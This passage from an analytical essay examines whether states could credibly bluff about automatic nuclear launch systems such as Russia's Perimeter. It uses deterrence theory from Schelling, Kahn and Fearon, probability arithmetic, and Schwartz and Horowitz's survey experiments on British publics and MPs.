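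A promise not to attack command networks would also be hard to verify. Schneider and colleagues warn that governments may have to refrain from cyberattacks on an enemy's nuclear command without being able to confirm that the enemy is doing the same. Such a promise might make automation less tempting, since the threat of an attack on their command system led some players in the researchers' wargame to consider it. But a government that feared a secret attack would still be unable to tell whether it was safe.

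A ban could still have some effect through politics. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a formal public commitment would make the consequences of cheating worse, especially if states also wrote it into their own laws. They suggest that governments could threaten sanctions if they learned through intelligence that another state was developing an automatic system. The ban might matter most to people inside the country, where an officer who objected to an automatic trigger, as Marshal Akhromeev reportedly did, could point out that it was illegal.

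## What counts as bluffing about automatic launch

A state that could not prove its automatic launch mode is off would find it just as hard to prove the mode is on. The secrecy that prevents proof also makes it easy to claim a system that does not exist. Making such a claim takes almost no effort, so a sensible adversary has little reason to believe it unless the state also does something that takes substantial resources.

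### A bluff and what resembles one

A bluff about forces or intentions has to be knowingly false and meant to sway the adversary. A government is bluffing if it says its missiles will launch by themselves when it knows an officer would have to give the order. Many statements that look like bluffs don't meet this definition.

A deliberately ambiguous speaker says nothing false. When Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand against the United States in 2025, he was referring to real Russian arrangements, and he left his audience to imagine how automatic they were. Journalists who exaggerate usually believe what they write, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's writer probably did when she described an artificial intelligence that decides whether to launch. Any officials who noticed her mistake and didn't correct it would benefit from it without lying.

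A speaker can also be honest and wrong. Khalin may believe that the rebuilt command post can retaliate automatically. If one damaged cable would stop it from working, his claim is mistaken, but it is not a bluff. An adversary's spy among the leaders could expose a bluff, but could not learn from them about a fault they didn't know existed.

A threat is harder to classify when the speaker has not decided whether to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) separates lying about facts from a purely tactical kind of fooling. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to twenty for something. The seller knows this, but the buyer says he will pay no more than sixteen. If the seller gives in, perhaps not even the buyer knows what he would have done otherwise. A president who threatens nuclear retaliation may likewise not know whether he would carry it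 out.

A claim of automatic launch is different because it concerns equipment and how it is set. The command post either would or would not send the order when its conditions were met, regardless of how the president felt at the time. A president who threatens to retaliate can later change his mind without having lied, but he is lying if he says a machine will retaliate when there is no such machine.

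General Korobushin's claim in 1992 that an automatic trigger was in place is the nearest thing to a known bluff in the history of Perimeter. He was bluffing if he had helped to block the trigger and nobody had revived it since, but the evidence that he was bluffing rests largely on Surikov's word.

### Four claims a bluffer can make

| Claim | How it could be false | What might expose the lie |
|---|---|---|
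| The system exists | Nobody has connected the sensors to the launch circuit | An engineer or a defector |
| It is switched on | The post is in automated mode, and an officer decides | A current order, or a spy in the command post |
| A stated event will trigger it | The real conditions are narrower | The event happens and nothing launches |
| Nobody can stop it | Somebody has kept a way to turn it off | Very little |

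A state could mix true claims with false ones. For example, it might have a real machine that reacts only to nuclear explosions, but announce that any attack on its bunkers would set it off. The lie would extend the machine's protection to conventional attacks without the risk that an air raid would trigger a nuclear launch.

The most important bluff is a state's false claim that it cannot stop an automatic launch. Schelling points out that a man who visibly carries explosives may deter an attacker much better if he has no control over them. He also mentions trucks with signs warning that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. A robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver. If the driver has a hidden key, the sign is a bluff even though the alarm is real.

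Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and announced that a machine would launch a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. If NATO intervened and the Russian president had a secret off switch, he would have to choose between starting a nuclear war and backing down, almost as he would without the machine. The machine would change only what happened if he did nothing. That adds some danger, because he might hesitate too long or his order to switch it off might not get through, but it does little to commit him to a launch.

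A hypothetical example shows how much a secret off switch matters. Suppose NATO thinks that a president who had to decide would launch 5 percent of the time and an unstoppable machine would launch 90 percent of the time. If NATO is 80 percent sure that the machine is real and turned on, it would estimate a 73 percent chance of a launch. If it also thinks there is a 75 percent chance that any such machine has a secret off switch, NATO's estimate falls to 22 percent.

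The owner of an automated launch system has good reason to lie about having an override switch, even if it has told the truth about everything else. A secret switch removes much of the danger of an accident while the adversary still fears the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, accept that designers might well program an override into such a system. An adversary should therefore expect a hidden switch even in a system it knows is real.

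An owner also could not settle the matter permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals who feared its future AI. It distinguishes costly signals from actions that make an option difficult or impossible to take, and warns that a government's intentions can change with its personnel. Even if a leader truly had no off switch, a successor might order the engineers to install one.

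The off switch matters much less if the machine's only purpose is to retaliate after the leaders are killed, because a president killed in the first strike cannot use it. In that case, a state with a system like the one Yarynich described would gain more by falsely telling the enemy that the duty officers in the bunker had no power to refuse than by lying about the switch.

### Why an unstoppable machine would deter, and why Kahn rejected it

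Carrying out a nuclear threat would usually be disastrous for the state that made it. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg treats this as the threatener's basic problem in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish or accept the result. Because punishing the victim would also harm the threatener, the victim has reason to doubt that the threatener will do it.

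Schelling's solution is to make the threat true. He imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now be a bad deal for him, so he no longer has to pretend that it would. If the seller can see the bet and cannot undo it, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

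The bet's weakness is that the seller can pay the third person to cancel it. An automatic launch system has the same weakness if anyone can still cancel the launch, because the adversary can pressure that person. Kahn's doomsday machine was an attempt to leave nobody with the power to cancel.

Kahn described a doomsday machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, and Air Force Magazine reprinted the description as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would build and bury a device that could kill everyone on Earth, linked to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. Kahn wrote that, programming errors aside, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack.

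He then imagined a more ambitious version, in which the computer followed world affairs and destroyed the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule on a published list. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from building such a machine, so the two sides could not both comply.

Kahn rejected the machine mainly because people could not control it well enough. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Letting leaders decide when to set it off would not solve the problem, because no country would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world. He also expected many people to find building such a machine more provocative than anything short of an attack.

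According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn co-founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. It is hard to build a weapon that is both inexorable and controllable, but a bluff seems to offer both, because the enemy believes the machine is unstoppable even though its owner knows it will never start.

Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the idea of a Doomsday Machine. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy one. If sane governments do not build such machines, an enemy can infer that a government claiming to have one is probably lying. However, Kahn attributed the refusal partly to both superpowers being fairly content with the world as it was, so a desperate government might think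 differently.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A state can also make a threat without claiming that a launch is certain. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener says that war may follow and that even he cannot be completely sure whether it will. In a crisis, for example, both sides put their forces on alert, which makes a false alarm or a mistake more likely. War can then start even if neither government prefers it.

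An automatic system with imperfect sensors would create this kind of danger while it was switched on, but a fictitious system would not. Schelling insisted that a government cannot raise the risk of war just by telling an enemy that yesterday's 2 percent risk is now 7 percent. It also has to do something that loosens its own control.

A false claim about chance is safer to make than a false claim about certainty because it is harder to expose. If a state says that its machine will certainly launch when a border is crossed, one crossing without a launch shows that the state was wrong or lying. If it claims only a 5 percent risk at each crossing, even five crossings without a launch would be weak evidence of a bluff, since that would happen about 77 percent of the time if the risk were real.

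### Why a free claim should change nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check, though they can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites Crawford and Sobel's well-known result that communication can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are more closely aligned. Nuclear rivals both want to avoid an accidental launch, so the owner of an automatic launch system might truthfully warn an enemy not to do something that could confuse its sensors. But the two sides have opposite interests in whether the enemy is afraid, and a state with no sensors could send the same warning to frighten it.

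In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, ten have an automatic launch system. If claiming to have one is useful and has no drawbacks, all 100 will claim it, and an adversary will learn nothing from the claim. The table shows how this changes when some governments make no claim.

| Who makes the claim | Honest claimants | Bluffers | Chance that a claimant has the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 90 | 10% |
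| Half of the owners keep their systems secret | 5 | 90 | About 5% |
| A cost discourages two-thirds of the bluffers | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| A cost discourages all the bluffers | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If some owners hide their systems, as the Soviet Union hid Perimeter, a public claim can be slight evidence that the claimant has no system. The earlier Bayes' rule example used a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a public claim, which assumed that owners were a little more likely to make one than governments without a system. If owners are less likely to make one, the ratio falls below 1.

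### What a convincing signal would have to cost

A costly signal is an act that a bluffer would find too expensive or risky to copy. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by accepting a loss in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out a threat, typically because their own public would punish them. These later penalties are called audience costs.

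Suppose a rival will seize a province worth 100 to a state unless it believes the state has an automatic launch system. If the rival believes this, there is an 80 percent chance it will stay away, so a successful bluff is worth 80. Bluffers will copy a signal that costs 50, because they still come out 30 ahead. If the signal costs 81, they lose by copying it, and only a state with a real system has any reason to send it.

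*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule in a formal model, where the signal's cost has to match what a bluffer would gain by convincing the other side. The honest defender is willing to bear that cost because it values the disputed object more. The owner of an automatic system has a further reason to bear it, because if the rival doesn't believe in the machine and attacks, the machine starts a nuclear war. If the owner's loss from such a war would be 1,000, reducing its probability from 100 to 20 percent is worth 800, and the owner should gladly accept a cost of 81.

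A much cheaper signal could work if it were harder for a bluffer to send, because only the bluffer's cost has to exceed 80. For example, an owner might spend 10 demonstrating equipment it already had, while a bluffer would have to spend 90 on a convincing replica.

Tying hands requires a larger penalty because the bluffer incurs it only if the rival attacks anyway. In the example, that happens 20 percent of the time, so the penalty has to exceed 400 to outweigh a gain of 80. If the bluffer could avoid blame half the time, perhaps by saying it had switched the machine off to spare humanity, the penalty would have to exceed 800. Rivals test a more persuasive claim less often, so the penalty for bluffing has to be larger.

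In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whichever kind of signal they use. He recognised this as a puzzle, because real leaders sometimes bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers one explanation. Mobilising an army costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes, and in a model that includes both effects, leaders can gain from bluffing.

Sawada and colleagues offer another, which fits automatic launch better. When leaders can create only small audience costs, weak defenders copy strong ones. In one of their numerical examples, a weak defender values the disputed object at 0.8. The defender would have to risk a penalty of at least 1.02 to end bluffing, but can risk only 0.6. There is little evidence that real audience costs are usually large enough to commit a leader.

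They suggest that automated algorithms could help by committing a state in advance to how it will signal its resolve. Such an algorithm might, for example, issue warnings or use up ammunition, while the state could still decide whether to fight. But they leave for later research what happens if the owner can intervene in the algorithm, and a bluff about automatic launch depends on the owner being able to intervene.

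### Signals a state could send, and how to fake them

The most obvious way for a state to show that its launch system is automatic is a public test, in which it launches a command rocket and lets foreigners watch a missile leave its silo in response. But a state whose officers make the decision could stage the same test by having someone in the bunker press a button. A more convincing demonstration would let foreign observers set off a sensor themselves and follow the signal to a disarmed missile. That would reveal a good deal about how to defeat the system, and the state could still switch off automatic mode after the observers left.

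Visible sensors are even easier to copy. A state could put radiation and seismic detectors all over the country without connecting them to anything. It might want them anyway, because officers deciding on retaliation also need to know where bombs have exploded, and in that case using them to bluff would add almost no cost.

Kosvinsky Kamen has the same problem on a much larger scale. Russia's spending there is a believable sign that it wants to be able to retaliate, but it is weak evidence of automation, because officers would need much the same bunker as a machine. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found in experiments that high costs could make signals more credible whether the sender paid in advance, later or in instalments. But the cost has to be tied to what the sender is claiming. Here the claim is that a launch needs no human decision, and removing that decision may cost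 no more than a switch.

A leader could also stake his reputation by announcing publicly that the system was on. If the enemy crossed the line and nothing happened, everyone would know that he had lied or lost his nerve. But it is hard to imagine his own citizens punishing him, because they would be alive as a result. Foreign governments would trust his next threat less, though that loss may be small compared with what the bluff could win.

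The greatest drawback of a real automatic system is the risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. Only a state that has such a system runs this risk, but the enemy cannot see the risk and so cannot use it to tell a real system from a bluff. A state could make the risk visible by disclosing that its system had nearly launched, but a bluffing state might invent such an incident to appear dangerous.

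### When an adversary would believe the claim

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz expect governments to doubt claims of automatic launch, partly because a state that could benefit from automation could get the same benefit by pretending to have it, without the danger. But they also describe circumstances in which such a claim might succeed.

Recent progress in AI has made automatic launch technically plausible. This removes one reason to doubt claims to have such a system, whether they are true or bluffs. The technology was never much of an obstacle, though, since Surikov said that he and his colleagues had designed a trigger using Soviet sensors.

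High stakes could also make a claim more believable, as could an autocrat's known distrust of his generals. A leader who was losing a war might take a risk he would reject in peacetime. Kahn's explanation for why the superpowers refused to build a doomsday machine supports this. But a losing leader also has more to gain from lying. His desperation should make an adversary think it more likely that he has automated his forces, but give less weight to his claim that he has.

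Schwartz and Horowitz expect that truthful claims would make later ones more believable and that a leader caught lying would lose credibility. The second effect seems more likely than the first. If a claim of automatic launch deters an attack, nobody learns whether the machine was real, so even thirty years of successful deterrence would give a government no evidence that it had been honest.

Intelligence is the most useful of the conditions Schwartz and Horowitz mention, because a spy or an intercepted order can reveal whether a state has the system or is bluffing, but it is hard to get. In their survey experiments, they told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, so the results don't show how people would react to an unconfirmed claim.

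However, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an adversary doesn't have to be certain the system is real, since a reasonable chance may be enough to make a government consider backing down. If an attacker would gain 1 from taking a province and lose 100 from nuclear retaliation, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss larger than the gain. But an attacker who already put the chance at 2 percent would not have attacked even without hearing the claim, so it would be wrong to credit the bluff with deterring it.

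## Whether a fictitious automatic system deters

A bluff about automatic launch deters only if it stops an attack that the threat of human retaliation would not have stopped. It can therefore work only on an attacker who would risk human retaliation but takes the claim of an automatic system seriously enough to hold back.

The argument that a fictitious automatic system could deter an attack has three premises. First, the adversary doubts that the bluffing state's leaders would or could retaliate. Second, it thinks the system might be real and switched on. Third, that chance is large enough to change its decision. Each premise is plausible in some situations, but the system is often hardest to believe in when people are least likely to retaliate.

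### How much a doubtful machine adds

The attacker can estimate the risk from three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is real and switched on, *a* the chance that such a machine would fire, and *r* the chance that people would retaliate without one.

Chance of retaliation = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Suppose the attacker thinks a real machine would fire 95 percent of the time. The table shows the total risk if the attacker puts the chance that such a machine exists at 10 percent or at 50 percent.

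| What the attacker plans | Chance that people retaliate | Total risk if p is 10% | Total risk if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited intervention | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| A strike that kills the leaders | 30% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| A large nuclear attack that leaves the leaders in command | 90% | 90.5% | 92.5% |

The machine adds p × (a − r), so it adds most where people are least likely to act and almost nothing to a threat that everyone already believes. If the attacker thought people were more reliable than the machine, believing in the machine would slightly lower the estimate.

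Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces a passage in which Schelling makes a similar distinction. He thought that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated. A state has to work to make its threats over places abroad credible, and some of those will look like bluffs whatever it does. Russia might need an automatic system to make a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia credible, but it does not need one for a threat to retaliate for the destruction of Moscow.

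Raising the risk of retaliation deters an attacker only if the new risk exceeds what the attacker will accept. An attacker who would gain 10 from a limited intervention and lose 100 from retaliation should go ahead if the risk is below 10 percent. The bluff raises the risk from 5 to 14 percent, which is enough to deter this attacker. If the gain were only 4, the attacker would have held back without the bluff, and if it were 20, the attacker would go ahead despite it. The bluff therefore works only on attackers whose limit lies between 5 and 14 percent. For a strike on the leaders, the range is 30 to 36.5 percent, and few governments would accept a 30 percent chance of nuclear retaliation but refuse a 36.5 percent chance.

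The table also overstates the effect of a bluff, because it compares the bluff with a case in which the attacker is certain that no machine exists. After decades of stories about Perimeter, no planner is certain of that about Russia. Suppose the attacker already thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the machine is real, and a public claim raises this to 11.8 percent, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The risk of retaliation for a limited intervention then rises from 14 to 15.6 percent. The claim adds less than two percentage points to the risk, compared with the nine that the earlier suspicion had already added.

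A state with Russia's reputation might deter nearly as well by saying nothing about whether it has an automatic system as by claiming to have one. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that a government might deliberately leave the matter ambiguous, much as Washington does about defending Taiwan. This would preserve some of the fear and leave the government less exposed if an adversary called its bluff.

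### Doubts about human retaliation

In his lecture on blackmail, Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. With a fictitious automatic system, the threatener only pretends to have bound himself irrevocably. If the victim only half believes in the system, it may still help by making him unsure what the threatener would do.

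There is decent evidence that adversaries doubt nuclear threats made for conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little sign in statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

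The objection is that people may retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Psychological biases, such as growing numb to large numbers of deaths, increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. Suppose an attacker expected the enemy's leaders to react similarly and put the chance of human retaliation at 40 percent instead of 5. A machine with a 10 percent chance of being real would then add only 5.5 points to the risk of retaliation instead of 9.

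However, anger in a survey is weak evidence of what a leader would do, because none of the respondents had to give the order. Even in an exercise, Brezhnev's hand trembled when he had to press a button. Anger would also matter less after a decapitation strike, which is intended to leave no one able to order retaliation.

An attacker may also doubt that the other side could retaliate. Shanahan warns that AI systems that reliably find submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to strike back. A bluff about automatic launch would not remove the attacker's doubt, because a machine that sends launch orders can't fire missiles that were sunk with their submarine. The attacker would think retaliation less likely whether a machine or people gave the order. The bluff helps only if the attacker expects the weapons to survive but the order not to reach them.

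### Belief in the machine

In Schneider's wargame, some teams turned to automation when they feared losing control of their forces, and an adversary can't rule out that a frightened government has done the same. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a repost of a magazine article, she recalled that teams did this in many games, and that it unsettled her more than other players' decision to let officers at the missile sites judge for themselves. This is the best reply to the obvious objection to the premise about belief, which is that it is easy to claim to have an automatic system and leaders hate giving up control, so the adversary should put the chance of a real one close to zero.

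*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear systems depend on technological progress and on their beliefs about it. A government that overrates AI might install it too early. The adversary therefore has to judge how good the claimant thinks its technology is, which may be quite different from how good it is.

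These replies are much better for a state that fears a decapitation strike than for one that is seizing a neighbour's territory. Fear of losing its leaders gives a state a reason to build the system, while a state that only wants to keep others out of a limited war has a reason to claim it has one, whether or not it does. Schwartz and Horowitz think adversaries may be especially sceptical when the stakes are low and the aim is offensive.

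The possibility of a secret off switch widens the gap. Suppose the attacker planning a limited intervention thinks there is a 75 percent chance that any real machine has a switch that would return the decision to the president. The chance that a real machine would fire then falls from 95 to about 28 percent, and the total risk falls from 14 to about 7 percent, only two points higher than with no machine. After a decapitation strike, no president would be left to use the switch, so the estimate would remain 36.5 percent.

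The bluff is thus most believable when it protects the leaders, but then it can deter only an attacker already willing to take a very high risk. It could in principle deter many more attackers in a limited war, but they have better reasons to ignore it.

### Acting on a small chance

The non-zero chance that Schwartz and Horowitz treat as a minimum is usually too small to change a decision. An attacker will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the system is real is at least (t − r)/(a − r), where *t* is the highest risk it will accept. For an attacker planning a limited intervention who would accept a 10 percent risk, this threshold is nearly 6 percent. If the attacker would accept a 20 percent risk, the threshold is almost 17 percent. For a desperate government that would accept a 50 percent risk to kill the enemy's leaders, it is 31 percent.

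Real people may be easier to deter than this arithmetic suggests. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when the odds are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than they estimate, though they don't expect it. An attacker who puts the risk at 8 percent might therefore act as though it were 12 percent.

An attacker's caution about unclear odds would help a bluffer, because the odds that a secret machine would start a nuclear war are especially hard to estimate. But the odds that a president would start one are also hard to estimate, so the attacker may already be assuming the worst. The bluff gains from this caution only to the extent that it makes the odds harder to estimate than they were.

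The historical record can't easily show how often governments give in to nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides in the debate have paid too little attention to strategic selection, meaning that governments choose which disputes to enter. A government that would give in to a nuclear threat may avoid the dispute altogether, so the record would over-represent governments that were ready to resist. A long list of failed threats would then understate how much nuclear weapons influence behaviour.

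For automatic systems there is hardly any record at all, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz turned to experiments.

### Three experiments with a confirmed machine

All three experiments use a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a fellow NATO member that Britain has a treaty duty to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

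Schwartz and Horowitz then varied who would carry out the threat. In the version with human control, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it instead, and Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

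Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also rated their support for or opposition to Britain joining its allies in crossing it on a seven-point scale, as a measure of their willingness to back down.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
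| Versions each person compared | None; each read one | None; each read one | Both, in random order |
| Text stated who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on willingness to back down | Up | Up, but not significantly | Up 9 points |
| Effect on expected chance of a nuclear accident | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

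In the first experiment, 20 percent of the people who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version, but overall support for crossing it stayed between 42 and 47 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's commitment to Estonia and partly to some respondents' belief that Russia was probably bluffing, even though they had read that the agencies had confirmed the order.

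Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automation would have drawbacks for Russia, making respondents feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and more attached to Britain's nuclear weapons. None of these attitudes changed significantly. They were already so strong when the threat left the launch decision to humans that automation had little room to strengthen them. A vaguer threat, tested separately, was less believable and less effective than either explicit one.

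For the second experiment, they removed the sentence about a computer making the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz give the increase in believability as over 13 points for a public sample of over 1,000, which probably refers to this experiment.

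The evidence doesn't establish that the possibility of an override weakened the threat, though the reasoning about secret off switches would suggest it did. The effect was in the same direction in both experiments, and its being statistically significant in only the first doesn't prove that the two really differed.

The third experiment is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. YouGov, a polling company, showed the revised text to 117 Members of Parliament. They were nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, a net shift of about ten MPs. But they thought Russia was no more likely to carry out the automated threat than the human one.

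Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, because it was unfamiliar and nobody could bargain with it, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Ellsberg described similar behaviour in 1961. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite when they had to explain to voters why they had abandoned Estonia.

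Both explanations are plausible, but neither matches the original argument, which holds that people back down because they think a nuclear strike has become more likely. In the first experiment, the public's belief in the threat accounted for part of the effect, but the politicians apparently did not respond for that reason.

### From a confirmed machine to a doubtful one

A bluffing state would not normally get the confirmation these respondents read, because the intelligence agencies would have no system to find. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this wording to compare strong versions of both threats. They accept that doubts about whether the system was on could make it less effective, and leave the role of doubt to later research.

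In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz cite the surveys to support their view that a reasonable chance that an automatic system is real may be enough to deter. They may be right, but no respondent in the surveys had to decide while unsure whether the system was real.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. If respondents fully believed the agencies, *p* was close to 1, and the 12.3 points in the first experiment are the whole difference between the machine and Putin. If the machine had a 10 percent chance of being real, that difference would add about 1.2 points. If willingness to back down shrank in proportion, the shift among the MPs would fall from about ten people to one.

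The MPs' answers are even worse for the bluffer, because they gave Russia about a 39 percent chance of using nuclear weapons whether Putin or a computer was in charge. With *a* and *r* equal, the formula gives the bluff no added deterrent effect, however firmly the target believes in the machine. Their figure is also far below the 95 percent used in the example, either because they doubted that the machine would fire or because they did not entirely trust the agencies. The politicians' answers give little support to the assumption that people see an automatic system as almost certain to launch.

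However, doubt about a claim may not reduce its effect proportionately, and the two explanations for the MPs' behaviour predict different results. If uncertainty made them cautious, an unconfirmed machine might frighten them almost as much as a confirmed one, because the risk would be even harder to estimate. But an unconfirmed machine would be a poor excuse to give voters, if that was what they wanted, since their opponents could accuse them of falling for a bluff.

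The experiments also cover only the conquest of Estonia and Britain's decision about whether to defend an ally. They leave out an attack meant to kill the enemy's leaders before a launch order can get through, which is the situation in which a claim of automatic launch is easiest to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that some leaders might see automation as a way to prevent such an attack, but they did not test this.

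### How to test a bluff

Researchers could test a bluff by keeping the Estonian scenario and changing what the agencies report. Each group would read one of these versions:

| What Putin announces | What the agencies report | What the group would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| He will decide himself | They confirm his order | The effect of a human threat |
| The response is automatic | They cannot tell whether the system exists | The effect of an unconfirmed claim |
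| The response is automatic | They put the chance that it is on at 10, 50 or 90 percent | How the effect changes with belief |
| Nothing about automation | They put the chance at 10 percent | The effect of suspicion without a claim |
| The response is automatic | They think he is lying | Whether a discredited claim still frightens people |
| The response is automatic | They confirm that the system is on | The effect that Schwartz and Horowitz measured |

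The most important comparison is between the unconfirmed claim and the human threat, because a bluffing leader has to choose between them. Comparing the groups that read about a 10 percent chance with and without an announcement would show whether Putin's announcement adds anything to what people already suspect.

Researchers should first ask respondents to estimate the chance that the system is real and switched on. Without that estimate, they couldn't tell someone who disbelieved the claim from someone who believed it and was willing to take the risk. Asking for a range as well as a best estimate would help test whether uncertainty makes people cautious. To test the political explanation, researchers could tell some respondents that the government is free to publish its intelligence and others that the government must keep it secret.

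A second scenario should put respondents in the attacker's place. They would advise a government that is considering a strike on an enemy's leaders, and the enemy would claim that its missiles would launch even if those leaders were killed. This would more directly test the purpose for which the Soviet Union considered automation.

Detecting small effects would require large samples. If 45 percent of people supported crossing Putin's line after a human threat, researchers would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-point drop at the usual level of significance. They would need about 1,900 per group for a drop half that size, and about 39,000 per group for a one-point drop. The House of Commons has only 650 members, so a survey that gave each group of British MPs a different version could not reliably detect an effect that small. Showing every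 MP several versions would reduce the number needed, but an MP who had just read about a confirmed machine might judge a doubtful one differently.

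## Whether a fictitious automatic system makes war more likely

A fictitious automatic launch system may deter few attackers, but unlike a real one, it cannot fire by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz give two examples of ordinary automation failing. A flight-control system caused fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading helped to erase hundreds of billions of dollars in share value within minutes in 2010. Enemies could also tamper with a real launch system. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, mentions corrupted data, faked signals and false-flag operations, in which an attacker poses as somebody else.

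| Situation | Deterrence gained | Risk that the machine fires by mistake | Adversary's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and announced | Some, if the adversary believes it | Yes | Avoids the stated triggers and looks for ways to disable the system |
| Real and secret | None beyond existing suspicion | Yes, and the adversary may set it off unknowingly | Carries on as before |
| Fictitious and believed | As much as a real system that the adversary believes in equally | None | The same as for a real, announced system |
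| Fictitious and doubted | Little | None | Ignores the claim or tests it |

A real, secret system is the worst of the four, because it deters nobody and the adversary doesn't know what to avoid. An adversary that believes in a fictitious system will respond as if it were real, and some of those responses could be dangerous, even though this case looks like the best of the four for the owner. The owner may also create risks by trying to make the story convincing. For example, if it launched a command rocket during a crisis to show that the system worked, the adversary's warning satellites would detect a missile taking off.

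### Attacking before the machine is on

An adversary who believes the machine exists has less reason to kill the leaders, because the machine would retaliate anyway, but more reason to destroy the machine at the start of a war. Adding the machine to a list of targets does not start a war, but announcing when it will be switched on might. Suppose an attacker expects a 30 percent chance of retaliation after a strike on the leaders, or 62.5 percent if there is an even chance that the machine is on. Normally the attacker could wait a week without increasing the 30 percent risk. If the leaders announce that they will switch the machine on at midnight, and the attacker thinks there is an even chance that they will, waiting past midnight raises the risk to 62.5 percent. An attacker who thinks war is coming anyway then has a reason to strike before midnight.

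Belyakov's plan to notify the adversary during a crisis could have created this problem even if the machine had been fictitious. A permanent claim, such as the one in North Korea's law, is safer in this respect because it sets no deadline. The danger is also limited to crises in which one side already expects an attack from the other, since few governments would otherwise accept a 30 percent risk of nuclear retaliation. An enemy trying to prevent retaliation would probably target Russia's post under Kosvinsky Kamen whether an officer or a machine was in charge.

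One account suggests that Perimeter made the United States more restrained. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, wrote that after learning of the system, the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leaders. They gave no source for this claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that senior American officials knew little about Perimeter.

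### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, mainly argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, so their article is an obvious place to look for evidence that one state's claim to have such a system leads another to build one.

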